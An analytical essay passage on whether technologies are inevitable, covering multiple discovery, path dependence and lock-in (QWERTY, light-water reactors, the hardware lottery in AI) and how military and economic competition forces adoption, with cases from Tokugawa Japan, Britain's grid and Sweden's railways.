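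A miss in this model means that nobody made the discovery in the period that λ covers, though somebody may make it later. The model is therefore consistent with Bostrom's conjecture that people eventually obtain every important capability, but it undermines the claim that they obtain each one promptly.

### How long a replacement would take

Multiple discovery is most useful for estimating counterfactual delay, which is how much later a technology would have arrived without a given person, project or decision. Clancy supposes that one scientist drops an idea and that the chance someone else will publish it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. If the idea is important enough to raise the annual chance to 10 per cent, that chance falls to 12 per cent. The average wait, which is one divided by the annual chance,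 falls from about 40 years to ten.

The annual chance probably doesn't stay constant. It may rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on to other questions. Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Potter's list includes some of these ideas, such as electrical induction, and he still found a high rate of multiples. But he calls this weak evidence because he did not separate these ideas from inventions that everybody wanted at the time.

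Kelly says that even Einstein was only about ten years ahead of everybody else on special relativity. This treats ten years as a rough maximum, but Kelly's source, Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, gave it as a minimum. Isaacson thought that somebody else would have found the theory, but "not for at least ten years or more".

The telephone is the most famous near-tie. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress. Barnett and colleagues call the two designs almost identical. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy*, Bell had written his application around a magnetic device that produced only muffled sounds. Gray sketched his telephone three days before the filing. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) notes that Bell did not sketch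 a comparable device until 9 March, 24 days after the filing.

Bell and Gray also started from the same problem of sending several telegraph messages at once. Independent inventors often share a background like this. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Their agreement is good evidence that biology could have reached the theory without either man. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Malthus had written nothing, because that would have affected both of them. On a smaller scale, Painter and colleagues used citations and co-authorship to judge 19 of 22 simultaneous papers independent, and they also attribute the coincidences to a common pool of knowledge.

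Secrecy during the Second World War isolated several teams of physicists who had started with the same published science. Six of them, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each derived the four-factor formula, which helps physicists work out whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. No single team, then, seems to have been necessary for the formula's discovery. But the teams wrote it differently and made different assumptions, and four of them largely ignored it as mere theory. Only two teams, including the one that went on to build the bomb, used it in their experiments.

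The longer scientific communities are separated, the more their research subjects differ. The First World War cut scientists off from journals and conferences on the other side, and their citations of enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects diverged further with each year of the war. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

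Neither case refutes the idea that if one person hadn't made an important discovery, someone else would have. Titles show what people worked on, and two groups can choose different subjects without either missing anything important. Clancy also notes that the arrival of Soviet work didn't obviously transform American mathematics, perhaps because the Americans already had the most important results. He would like somebody to take the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and check how many had an American counterpart, which would be a much better test than another list of famous simultaneous discoveries.

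### Sequences in separated societies

Multiples within one scientific culture can't show whether a different culture would have followed the same order, so people have also looked at societies that developed far apart. Kelly used a catalogue by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, he compared their order across the three regions and got a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the 22 innovations that also appeared in the Americas, he compared all four regions and got 0.85.

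These high figures establish less than Kelly thinks. Suppose 52 inventions fall into four long eras of 13 each. Two regions go through the eras in the same order, but the order of inventions within each era is random. An ordinary rank correlation between the regions would still average about 0.94, because most pairs of inventions belong to different eras. A correlation of 0.93 is therefore good evidence that stone blades come long before weaving, but it can't settle the order of inventions that arrive close together.

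Troeng also listed only innovations that appeared in at least three regions, so anything that one region never invented can't lower the correlation. And the regions weren't fully independent, since the first people to reach the Americas brought fire and stone tools with them. Kelly and a research librarian later compared 83 more recent inventions, such as the loom and the magnet, and again found similar sequences in Asia, Europe and the Americas. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of the chapter, Kelly concedes that these inventions are less certain to be independent.

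Some of his sequences are wrong. He writes that metalworking always follows pottery, but people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered natural copper into tools thousands of years before anyone there made pots. He also says that people on four continents independently discovered steel, although nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived.

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro studied the question in the 1960s using scale analysis. He recorded which cultural traits from a long list each society had, then ranked the societies by how many traits they had and the traits by how many societies had them. If every society with cities also has farming, but many farming societies have no cities, farming probably came first. When most traits follow this pattern, the ranking suggests the order in which they developed.

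Carneiro's tables looked broadly like staircases, which supports a rough common order. But scale analysis infers history from societies at a single stage of their development, so it can't easily distinguish a trait that people acquire early from one that they seldom lose. Neighbouring societies also copy each other, so a hundred societies provide fewer than a hundred independent tests. And as with Kelly's correlations, the order is much clearer for traits at opposite ends of the staircase than for traits close together on it.

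The Seshat project, a large database of past societies, also includes dates. Turchin and colleagues (2018) used it to study 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine features, including population, levels of government, writing and money, and found that a single dimension captured about three-quarters of the variation, so societies that scored high on one feature tended to score high on the others. This is good evidence that large states resemble each other in broad ways, but not that inventions follow a sequence, because features can rise together in no fixed order.

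### The Aztec comparison

Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common in 1519, and add that separate civilisations independently developed metallurgy, writing and the wheel. The list is mostly fair, although the Spanish had not developed everything on it themselves. Indian mathematicians invented the number zero, for example, and Arab scholars passed it on. The comparison is therefore between the Americas and the pooled inventions of Europe, Asia and North Africa.

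The wheel is a bad example of separate societies developing the same technologies in the same order. Archaeologists have found wheeled toys in Mesoamerica but no carts, and the Americas had no potter's wheels, rotating millstones or ploughs. Whoever made the toys understood that a wheel turns on an axle, so ignorance of the basic idea can't explain the lack of carts. The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no horses or oxen to pull them. In Eurasia, people had carts and ploughs long before they had empires with professional armies and tax officials. The Aztecs had the armies and officials without carts or ploughs, and moved their tribute by porter and canoe.

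The Incas are a similar exception for writing. They governed millions of people and built thousands of miles of road without a script, and kept their accounts on knotted cords. Scholars still debate whether the cords recorded more than numbers. In Mesopotamia, by contrast, scribes wrote on clay many centuries before the first empire.

Barnett and colleagues, who already accept that different civilisations wrote on different materials, can reply that local conditions explain these differences and that an empire needs some way of keeping records, whether on clay or on string. This reply supports only the claim that societies with similar problems acquire similar capabilities, which is close to Bostrom's position. They would still have to give up the claim that societies acquire the same technologies in the same order, because the Incas built an empire before they had writing and the Aztecs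 built one before they had carts.

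## How early accidents can fix a technology's path

Two societies with the same materials and needs could end up with different technologies because of an early accident. A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on early events, including accidental ones. Economists have mostly studied path dependence in technologies that become more attractive as more people use them, a condition they call increasing returns.

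Petrol cars are an example. As a factory sold more of them, its engineers learned more, so later models were cheaper and broke down less. As more people drove, shopkeepers began to stock petrol and mechanics learned to repair the engines. Each purchase therefore gave the next buyer a little more reason to choose petrol over steam. Sometimes the benefit comes directly from other users. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, points out that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects with use the same one.

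This process can end in lock-in, where switching to a rival technology has become too costly, even if the rival is better. It doesn't happen with every technology. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as people use more of it, because they build on the best dam sites first.

### Arthur's two technologies

The standard model is in W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur, who later simulated invention with logic circuits, first set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive in random order, and each must make a permanent choice on arrival. Half the buyers are type R and half are type S. When neither technology has any users, R-buyers prefer A and S-buyers prefer B. Each sale of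 a technology makes it more valuable to both types.

Suppose R-buyers initially value A at £95 more than B, S-buyers initially value B at £195 more than A, and each earlier sale adds £10 to a technology's value. At first every R-buyer takes A and every S-buyer takes B, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. If B gets 10 sales ahead, its extra users are worth £100 and R-buyers switch to it. If A gets 20 ahead, S-buyers switch to A. From then on everybody buys the leader, so its lead keeps growing.

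The chance that A wins is

$$P(A) = \frac{L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the leads at which A and B win over the other side's buyers. Here that is 10/(20 + 10), or one in three. On average it takes 200 sales for one technology to win. Somebody who knew all the values could therefore be certain that one technology would take the whole market, and could calculate the odds, but couldn't say which it would be. If each sale instead made a technology less attractive, buyers would drift towards whichever was behind, and the market would end up evenly split whatever order they arrived in.

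Arthur calls the order in which customers arrive a "small event", meaning something outside the observer's knowledge. A determinist could reply that a better-informed observer would have foreseen the winner. This may be true, but nobody can make that prediction in practice, because nobody knows the order in advance.

A market can lock in to the worse technology without any accident. Suppose all buyers are alike, technology A is worth £100 plus £1 for each earlier user of A, and technology B is worth £90 plus £3 for each earlier user of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does every later buyer. Once A has 20 users, it is worth £120 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth £150 if those 20 people had chosen it.

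Arthur simplifies the model by assuming that buyers can't wait and that nobody owns either technology. In real markets, a company that owned B and saw its potential could sell it at a loss until it caught up. He also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of extra users eventually level off. So the model shows that lock-in can happen, but not how often it does.

### The Pólya urn

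The mathematician George Pólya's urn model shows even more simply how chance can settle a market. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is blue, the urn then holds two blue balls and one red, so the next ball has a two-thirds chance of being blue.

After two draws, the chance that both were blue is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that both were red is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. More generally, any particular sequence of $n$ draws that includes $k$ blues has probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sequences, so

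$$P(k \text{ blues in } n \text{ draws}) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The probability does not depend on $k$, so every final share is equally likely at the start, though in any one run the share soon settles. The first draw moves it from 50 per cent to 67 or 33 per cent, but a draw from an evenly split urn of 1,000 balls moves it by only a twentieth of a percentage point.

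In this version, no colour ever takes the whole market. For one colour to take over, the leading colour's chance of coming up next must be greater than its share of the balls. Hand's *History Matters* describes how to simulate both kinds of urn on a spreadsheet. In the second kind, a colour with two-thirds of the balls has an 84 per cent chance of coming up next, and the urn quickly fills with one colour.

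The simple urn assumes that the two technologies are equally good, and dropping that assumption can change the result completely. If each blue ball is twice as likely to be drawn as each red one, blue's share approaches 100 per cent in practically every run, however badly it starts. If blue's advantage is only 10 per cent, blue still wins eventually, but the ratio of red to blue falls by a factor of only about 3.5 over the first million draws. An early accident can therefore matter for a very long time even if the better technology wins in the end. In the urn where being ahead helps more than proportionally, the worse colour can win permanently. How much accidents matter depends on how much better one technology is and how strongly people's choices reinforce each other, both of which are hard to measure in real markets.

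### QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that an alphabetical layout made his typewriter jam, so he rearranged the letters to make the typing bars come up from different directions. Remington, then a maker of sewing machines, built about 1,000 of the typewriters. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. August Dvorak's 1932 layout, which its supporters claimed was much faster, never caught on.

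Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the story famous among economists. David argued that a typist's training and an employer's machines are worth more when they match, and that changing the machines is much easier than retraining the typists. He also cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

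The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) re-examined this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found the Navy study badly designed and reported that Dvorak himself had probably run it. In a better experiment for the US government in 1956, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. As they continued training, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists training alongside them. Later ergonomic studies found that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of only a few per cent.

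This is a good reason to doubt that QWERTY is a costly mistake, but not much of a reason to doubt that its dominance was an accident. If several layouts were about equally good, QWERTY must have won for some reason other than quality. Similarly, drivers keep to the left in Britain and to the right in France, and neither rule is a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis accept this mild kind of path dependence, but they object to the claim that markets often get stuck with a technology that people knew to be worse and could have profitably replaced.

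Home video raises the same difficulty, because whether the worse technology won depends on which features are compared. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued Arthur's working paper, describes VHS as having beaten a technologically better rival, Betamax. But early Betamax tapes held only an hour, too short for a film, while VHS tapes held two.

### Steam cars and light-water reactors

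Arthur suggests that petrol cars beat steam cars partly by luck. He thinks petrol gained a decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. He cites a 1970 NASA estimate that a steam car need not weigh more than a petrol car and might cost no more to fuel.

A design on paper is weak evidence about what steam engineers could have built in 1910. It is also doubtful that petrol had already won by 1898, since American factories in 1900 still made fewer petrol cars than either steam or electric cars. Drivers are now switching to electric cars in large numbers, so whatever locked them into petrol lasted about a century but wasn't permanent.

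Nuclear power is a better case, because historians can identify the early event. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow down neutrons. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or gas and graphite. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argues that light water became dominant largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it intensively for submarines. By the time utilities wanted civilian reactors, engineers knew far more about light water than about the other designs, which many experts considered better.

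Hand modelled this as an urn with balls of three colours. He started with four balls for light water and one for each of the other two designs, then made 30 draws. Light water came first in nine of ten runs, usually with between 58 and 81 per cent of the market. Its real share at the end of Cowan's 31-year study was about 70 per cent. But Hand chose the head start arbitrarily, and his model leaves out cost and efficiency. It shows that a head start would have been enough to produce light water's dominance, but a better reactor would have been enough too.

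The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) gives some support to the second explanation. Light-water reactors outperformed the others in the Atomic Energy Commission's experimental and demonstration rounds. But the Navy's work would have helped light water do well in those trials, so the results don't separate merit from luck.

Utilities had also ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, roughly 70 large reactors, before the first full-scale light-water plants came online, so nobody yet knew what such plants would cost to run. An early lead may still have attracted these orders, but not because operators had learned to run each full-scale plant more cheaply than the last. Buyers must have relied on smaller reactors, the manufacturers' promises and each other's decisions.

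Other countries provide a rough comparison. Britain and France started with gas-cooled graphite reactors, and Canada developed heavy-water reactors that could run on natural uranium. France switched to light water around 1970, and Britain's most recently completed reactor, which opened in 1995, is also a light-water design. Canada stayed with heavy water. Different starting points therefore led to different reactors for decades, though the designs later converged somewhat. All four countries got electricity from nuclear power.

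### The bicycle

Arthur and Cowan study competition between designs that already work. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, study an earlier stage, when people disagree about what a working design is. In the 1870s the usual bicycle had a huge front wheel, which made it fast and dangerous. Athletic young men liked both the speed and the danger, while many women and older men considered the bicycle unusable. Pinch and Bijker argue that it was in effect two machines, one for each group, so engineers could not have given a single answer to whether it worked.

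The air-filled tyre, introduced in 1888, had the same problem. Its makers sold it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not mind, and spectators laughed at it. Then riders using air tyres began to win races, which gave racing cyclists a reason to want them. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres gradually replaced the high-wheeler for everybody.

This is good evidence that engineering alone did not define the problem, but weaker evidence that cyclists might have ended up with a different design. A low bicycle with air tyres was faster, safer and more comfortable, so it suited almost every group, and people would probably have found it again if history were re-run.

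A later decision had a clearer effect on the design. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the record for distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent, a bicycle that the rider pedals lying back. The sport's governing body responded by excluding recumbents from its races. If it had allowed them, racing bicycles might look quite different today.

### Replaying history

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and he expected a radically different result each time. In *Convergence*, Kevin Kelly applies the same thought experiment to technology and expects a very similar sequence of inventions. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a position between the two.

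He begins with reasons to side with Gould. Existing parts can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and people have explored these haphazardly. A few of the options they find get an early lead, often by accident, and keep it because success attracts further work.

But Clancy thinks Gould's conclusion goes too far for technology. Useful technologies may be a small part of what is possible, so different searches would tend to find the same ones. People can discover the same laws of nature by many routes. Inventors, unlike evolution, can also look ahead and avoid trying most of the bad combinations. Clancy concludes that policy can probably have a large effect on the "timing, sequence, and details" of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually.

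Printing fits Clancy's view well. Chinese printers had movable type about 400 years before Gutenberg, but it spread much less in China than in Europe, since a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters. The timing and effects differed greatly, but both societies ended up with cheap printed text. Clancy's view is therefore close to Bostrom's conjecture about capabilities, but it contradicts the fixed-sequence thesis because he expects the sequence to vary.

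Dafoe is more sceptical about accidents. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that many claims of path dependence are "probably overstated", because some paths were much more viable than others. He thinks that even a large early investment in a different path would often have left people where they are now. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that heavy early investment might have brought practical electric cars forward by five or ten years, though not to the 1920s.

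Britain's electricity supply is one of Dafoe's examples of costs overriding an early choice. Local power companies suited British ideas of local democracy, and he says they lasted until the Second World War, when they became too expensive. Parliament had already ordered a national grid in 1926, but the earlier date, if anything, strengthens his argument, because the local arrangement gave way sooner.

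Some critics of Barnett and colleagues make a different argument from history, that a few rare events have enormous effects, so small differences between one history and another don't average out. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, the Soviet leadership might have launched a real attack, although officers above him might also have doubted the warning.

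The statistical point is sound. If 100 independent events each move an invention's date a year forwards or backwards at random, the total shift is typically about ten years, so a single event that moves it by 200 years far outweighs their combined effect. But Petrov's decision is poor evidence against a fixed order. A nuclear war might have stopped research altogether, an exception that Bostrom's conjecture already allows for. If research had recovered, everything would have come later, perhaps in much the same order.

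An event can change the order of inventions only if it affects some lines of research more than others. The Second World War, for example, gave governments a reason to spend vast sums on an atomic bomb, which arrived years before any nuclear power station. Without the war, physicists who knew about fission might well have built the power station first.

### The hardware lottery

Early luck may also have shaped the design of AI systems. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, until cheap graphics cards arrived. Hooker worries that chips designed for today's neural networks will make it harder to try other approaches, such as capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision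 that runs poorly on these chips.

Researchers choose methods that run well on the chips they can get, and chip designers then improve the operations those researchers use most, which is another case of increasing returns. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, probably benefited because it can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics cards. The recurrent networks it replaced had to process them one at a time.

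Researchers have tested whether rival designs can do equally well with similar resources. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks, the older type to which AlexNet belongs, on about four billion labelled images. The networks recognised images about as well as transformers trained with comparable amounts of computing.

Waleffe and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for language in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, training models with eight billion parameters on the same data. Mamba keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text, while a transformer can access every earlier word. Mamba matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when it had to copy details from its input, such as a number from a phone list. A hybrid, mostly Mamba with a few transformer-style layers, beat the transformer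 on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

These results suggest that the transformer was not the only route to capable language models. But both comparisons used models much smaller than the largest of their time, and both tested designs that already ran well on existing chips. They can't show how good a design like capsule networks would be if engineers had spent a decade building chips for it. Hooker's complaint is that this kind of experiment costs a great deal.

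### Locking in a design or a capability

Most of these cases concern lock-in of a design, meaning that people are stuck with one way of doing something. Typists could still have typed on a different keyboard, and utilities could still have generated nuclear electricity with a different reactor. Lock-in of a capability means that people can't easily stop doing the thing at all. People in spread-out American cities can replace their petrol cars with electric ones, but they would struggle to give up driving.

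Evidence that an accident influenced which design succeeded doesn't show that the technology itself was avoidable. If the transformer owes its success to video games, powerful AI might still have arrived without them, since another design might have reached similar abilities somewhat later. And even if powerful AI is bound to arrive, it doesn't have to be a transformer.

The choice of design can affect how dangerous a capability is. For example, some language models work through a problem in written words before they answer. People can read those words for signs of trouble, although the words do not always accurately show how the model reached its answer. A model that did the same work entirely in internal numbers would be much harder to check. If both kinds performed equally well, most customers would have little reason to prefer either, and an early lead could decide which became standard.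 A modest effort to give the readable kind that lead might then have a lasting effect. If the unreadable kind performed much better, the same effort would probably only delay its adoption.

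## How competition forces adoption

People who want to keep a worse-performing design in use have to hold out against everyone who would gain by switching. Allan Dafoe bases his account of determinism on this kind of pressure. The historian Lynn White wrote in 1962 that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe accepts this but adds that military and economic competition "forces us through". He calls this view military–economic adaptationism.

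Suppose ten neighbouring kingdoms learn how to make guns. Nine dislike them, but the tenth equips its army with them. That kingdom wins a border war and gains land and taxes, which pay for more guns. Each of the other nine can now adopt guns too, give up territory or risk conquest. A century later, nearly all the surviving kingdoms have guns, although most of the original ten never wanted them.

Dafoe describes several levels at which ways of living succeed or fail. The lowest is people's psychology and local circumstances, which affect what they build, followed by culture, then military and economic competition, and finally the natural environment. A few artists can start a new kind of art because they like it, but to spread it everywhere they need money and must avoid antagonising stronger groups. A civilisation might defeat all its rivals and then collapse because it has exhausted its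 soil. Wars are common over centuries but rare in any one decade, so a historian who studies a single design office will seldom see a war force a decision.

Groups can also respond to a defeat that they only anticipate. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from the history of aviation. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel so that they can reject bad designs without crashing aeroplanes. Governments can likewise study other countries' defeats and change course before they suffer their own.

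But governments can misjudge what would defeat them. Between 1907 and 1914, Brazil, Argentina and Chile all ordered enormous battleships out of fear of each other, but the ships never fought one another. Dafoe acknowledges that an ideology of military greatness can explain such cases equally well. Vicarious selection therefore explains how competition works in peacetime, but it also means that people's beliefs have much of the influence constructivists always said they had.

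### How long refusal can last

The size of the advantage largely determines how long a group can refuse a technology. Suppose that adopters' resources grow faster than everybody else's by a constant rate $s$. If $A$ is the adopters' total and $N$ is the non-adopters' total, then after $t$ years

$$\frac{A(t)}{N(t)} = \frac{A(0)}{N(0)}\,e^{st}$$

If adopters start with 1 per cent of all resources, the ratio is 1 to 99. They reach half when $e^{st} = 99$, which takes about $4.6/s$ years.

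| Adopters' growth advantage per year | Years for adopters to go from 1% to half | Years for a refuser to fall to half the size of an equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,532 | 231 |
| 1% | 460 | 69 |
| 3% | 153 | 23 |
| 10% | 46 | 7 |
| 30% | 15 | 2 |

At 3 per cent a year, several generations could refuse the technology before adopters held half of all resources. At 30 per cent, the people who refused it would probably live to see that happen. A country with one strong rival has much less time, as the last column shows.

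Copying shortens these times. If non-adopters switch at a rate $c$ multiplied by the adopters' current share, the ratio grows by a factor of $e^{(s+c)t}$. With a 3 per cent growth advantage and a copying rate of 10 per cent, adopters reach half in 35 years instead of 153. A technology can therefore spread quickly even if refusing it would have been only a small disadvantage, so rapid adoption alone is poor evidence that competition forced people to adopt it.

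The formula also leaves out war and distance. Rivals can conquer a society that refuses a technology even while it is still rich, but if they cannot reach it, it may survive however far it falls behind.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe looked for a society that had chosen to resist military and economic pressure, to see what ended that choice. He settled on Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868.

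Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. The island's lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's ministry of land and transport. Armies used guns heavily in the civil wars that ended with Tokugawa rule. In Dafoe's account, the shogunate then gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until people had forgotten how. Japan "lost the technology", he says, and managed without it for about 200 years.

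This is wrong about the guns. The shogunate did restrict who could make and own them, but MLIT notes that gunsmiths kept supplying it with weapons. Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, reports estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in circulation at any given time. Many belonged to peasants, who used them to scare or kill animals that damaged their crops. The historian David Howell argues that rural people came to see guns mainly as farm equipment. Guns also appeared in official ceremonies, which *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) studies as a form of political display.

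The Tokugawa regulated guns and had no wars to use them in. Japanese gunsmiths kept making matchlocks while Europeans moved on to flintlocks and then percussion locks. By 1853 Japan's more serious gaps were in steam power and heavy artillery, and restrictions on muskets can't explain why it had no steamships. The case is better evidence of what happens to a country at peace and largely closed to foreigners than of what happens when a country gives up a weapon.

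Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) quotes the abstract of an economic paper on why guns brought peace to some societies but not others. In its theory, deadlier weapons deter attacks but make people less likely to live to enjoy what they build. Where peaceful work pays well, deterrence is the stronger effect and people keep investing, but where it pays badly, violence leads to more violence. The paper applies the theory to Tokugawa Japan, where guns coexisted with two centuries of peace, and to West Africa and Native American nations, where guns acquired through trade led to escalation. If this is right, a society's prosperity helps determine whether a new weapon sets off the kind of competition that Dafoe describes.

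In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan to demand that it open to trade. Dafoe recounts that the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships when he came back for an answer, and Perry said he would bring more. He returned with more ships, and Japan signed a treaty in 1854. About 15 years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, and the new government then sent people abroad to learn Western industry.

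Some Japanese leaders had started to respond years before Perry came. In 1842, after hearing that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War, the shogunate relaxed its standing order to drive off foreign ships. In 1850 the domain of Saga built a furnace for casting iron cannon, using a Dutch manual. This complicates Dafoe's account, in which Perry's visit changed everything, but it is excellent evidence of vicarious selection, because Saga acted without having been attacked.

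His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that Japan could safely fall behind only because it was an island. A kingdom on the Asian steppe would have had to keep up with its neighbours. That seems right. If a rival's economy had matched Japan's in 1603 and grown 1 per cent a year faster, it would have been 12 times the size of Japan's by 1853, but this would have mattered little until the rival could send a fleet.

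Dafoe chose Japan because most other cases are messier, so Japan's example can't show how often competition overrides a society's choice. Europe is one of the messier cases. Many historians have argued that gunpowder and the fortresses built to resist it forced European states to raise larger armies. *Guns and Government* (2017) points out that the castles Edward I built in Wales in the thirteenth century were a match for many sixteenth-century forts, yet did not lead to armies as large as those of the sixteenth century. European armies also grew in three bursts separated by periods of stability, and the bursts had more to do with policy, administration and economic conditions than with new weapons. Competition may have rewarded states for being able to tax and organise at least as much as for having guns.

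### Britain's electricity grid

Economic pressure worked more gently in the case of Britain's electricity grid, an example Dafoe takes from the historian Thomas Hughes. During the First World War, munitions factories needed far more electricity, but neighbouring local suppliers couldn't easily share it because they used different voltages and frequencies. Parliament ordered the grid in 1926, and much of it was running by the mid-1930s.

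No foreign power forced Britain to build the grid, and the country kept its old system of isolated power stations for several years after the First World War exposed its faults. Even after the grid was built, hundreds of municipal and private suppliers went on distributing electricity locally until the government nationalised the industry in 1948. The cost of isolated power stations was a strong reason to connect them, but it did not determine who should own the wires in each town.

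### Testing the effect of rivalry

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tests whether countries adopt technologies faster when they have more to fear from each other. It tracks per-person use of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

The argument starts from domestic politics. New technologies hurt established firms, which lobby governments to block their adoption. But everybody in a country loses if a stronger state coerces it. As that danger grows, firms gain less from blocking a technology, its supporters push harder for it, and the government has its own reason to side with them. Stalin made this connection in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and would go under unless it caught up in ten.

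Milner and Solstad expected more danger when power was evenly spread, because a weaker state usually backs down against a much stronger one, while two near-equals may both escalate. They measured how concentrated power was in each year with

$$\text{concentration} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i^2 - \frac{1}{n}}{1-\frac{1}{n}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of states and $\pi_i$ is state $i$'s share of the world's power. The measure is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything. They calculated each share from population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use.

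Use of a technology grew by an estimated 4.26 per cent a year when concentration was average, doubling in about 16 years, and by 5.6 per cent when concentration was one standard deviation lower, doubling in about 12. Past changes in concentration also helped to predict later adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. This makes technology less likely to have driven the balance of power in the short run, but it doesn't rule out a common cause.

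The evidence is weaker than it looks from the more than 82,000 observations, because every country has the same concentration score in a given year. The data therefore contain only 188 separate scores, and most are close to the previous year's. Anything else that changed worldwide over the same decades could produce a similar pattern. When Milner and Solstad analysed yearly world averages and accounted for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect fell by about a third but remained clear.

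For more than 25 years, Sweden's parliament rejected proposals to pay for railways, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Private schemes failed too. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. People already knew that railways could move troops, so the war probably just made them care more about defence.

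Sweden is good evidence that competition forces adoption, but it gives only weak support for measuring competition by the concentration of world power. That concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. According to the statistical estimate, a fall of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year, which is hardly enough to explain such a reversal. A war between great powers seems a better explanation.

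All these results concern adoption. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the rate at which people invented the 20 technologies. Their work therefore supports Dafoe's claim that rivalry spreads technologies, but not the claim that inventions come in a fixed order.

### Why adoption can take decades

A country can see the advantage of a technology, want it badly, and still take many years to adopt it. This is especially likely with general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) defines these as technologies that keep improving, can be used almost everywhere, and need changes in other technologies to deliver their full benefit. American factories did not adopt electricity on a large scale until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions. To get the most from it, owners had to replace a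 central source of power with separate motors and rearrange their machines.

Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology, even though they had rivals. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would undermine their authority aboard ship. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, when a civilian with similar skills could earn $100.

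Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia to find out what held back the slower adopters. Russia entered the First World War with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some as good as any in the world, and had launched the first submarine that could lay mines. Yet its army had almost no working signals system. At Tannenberg in 1914 the Germans intercepted its messages, learned its marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

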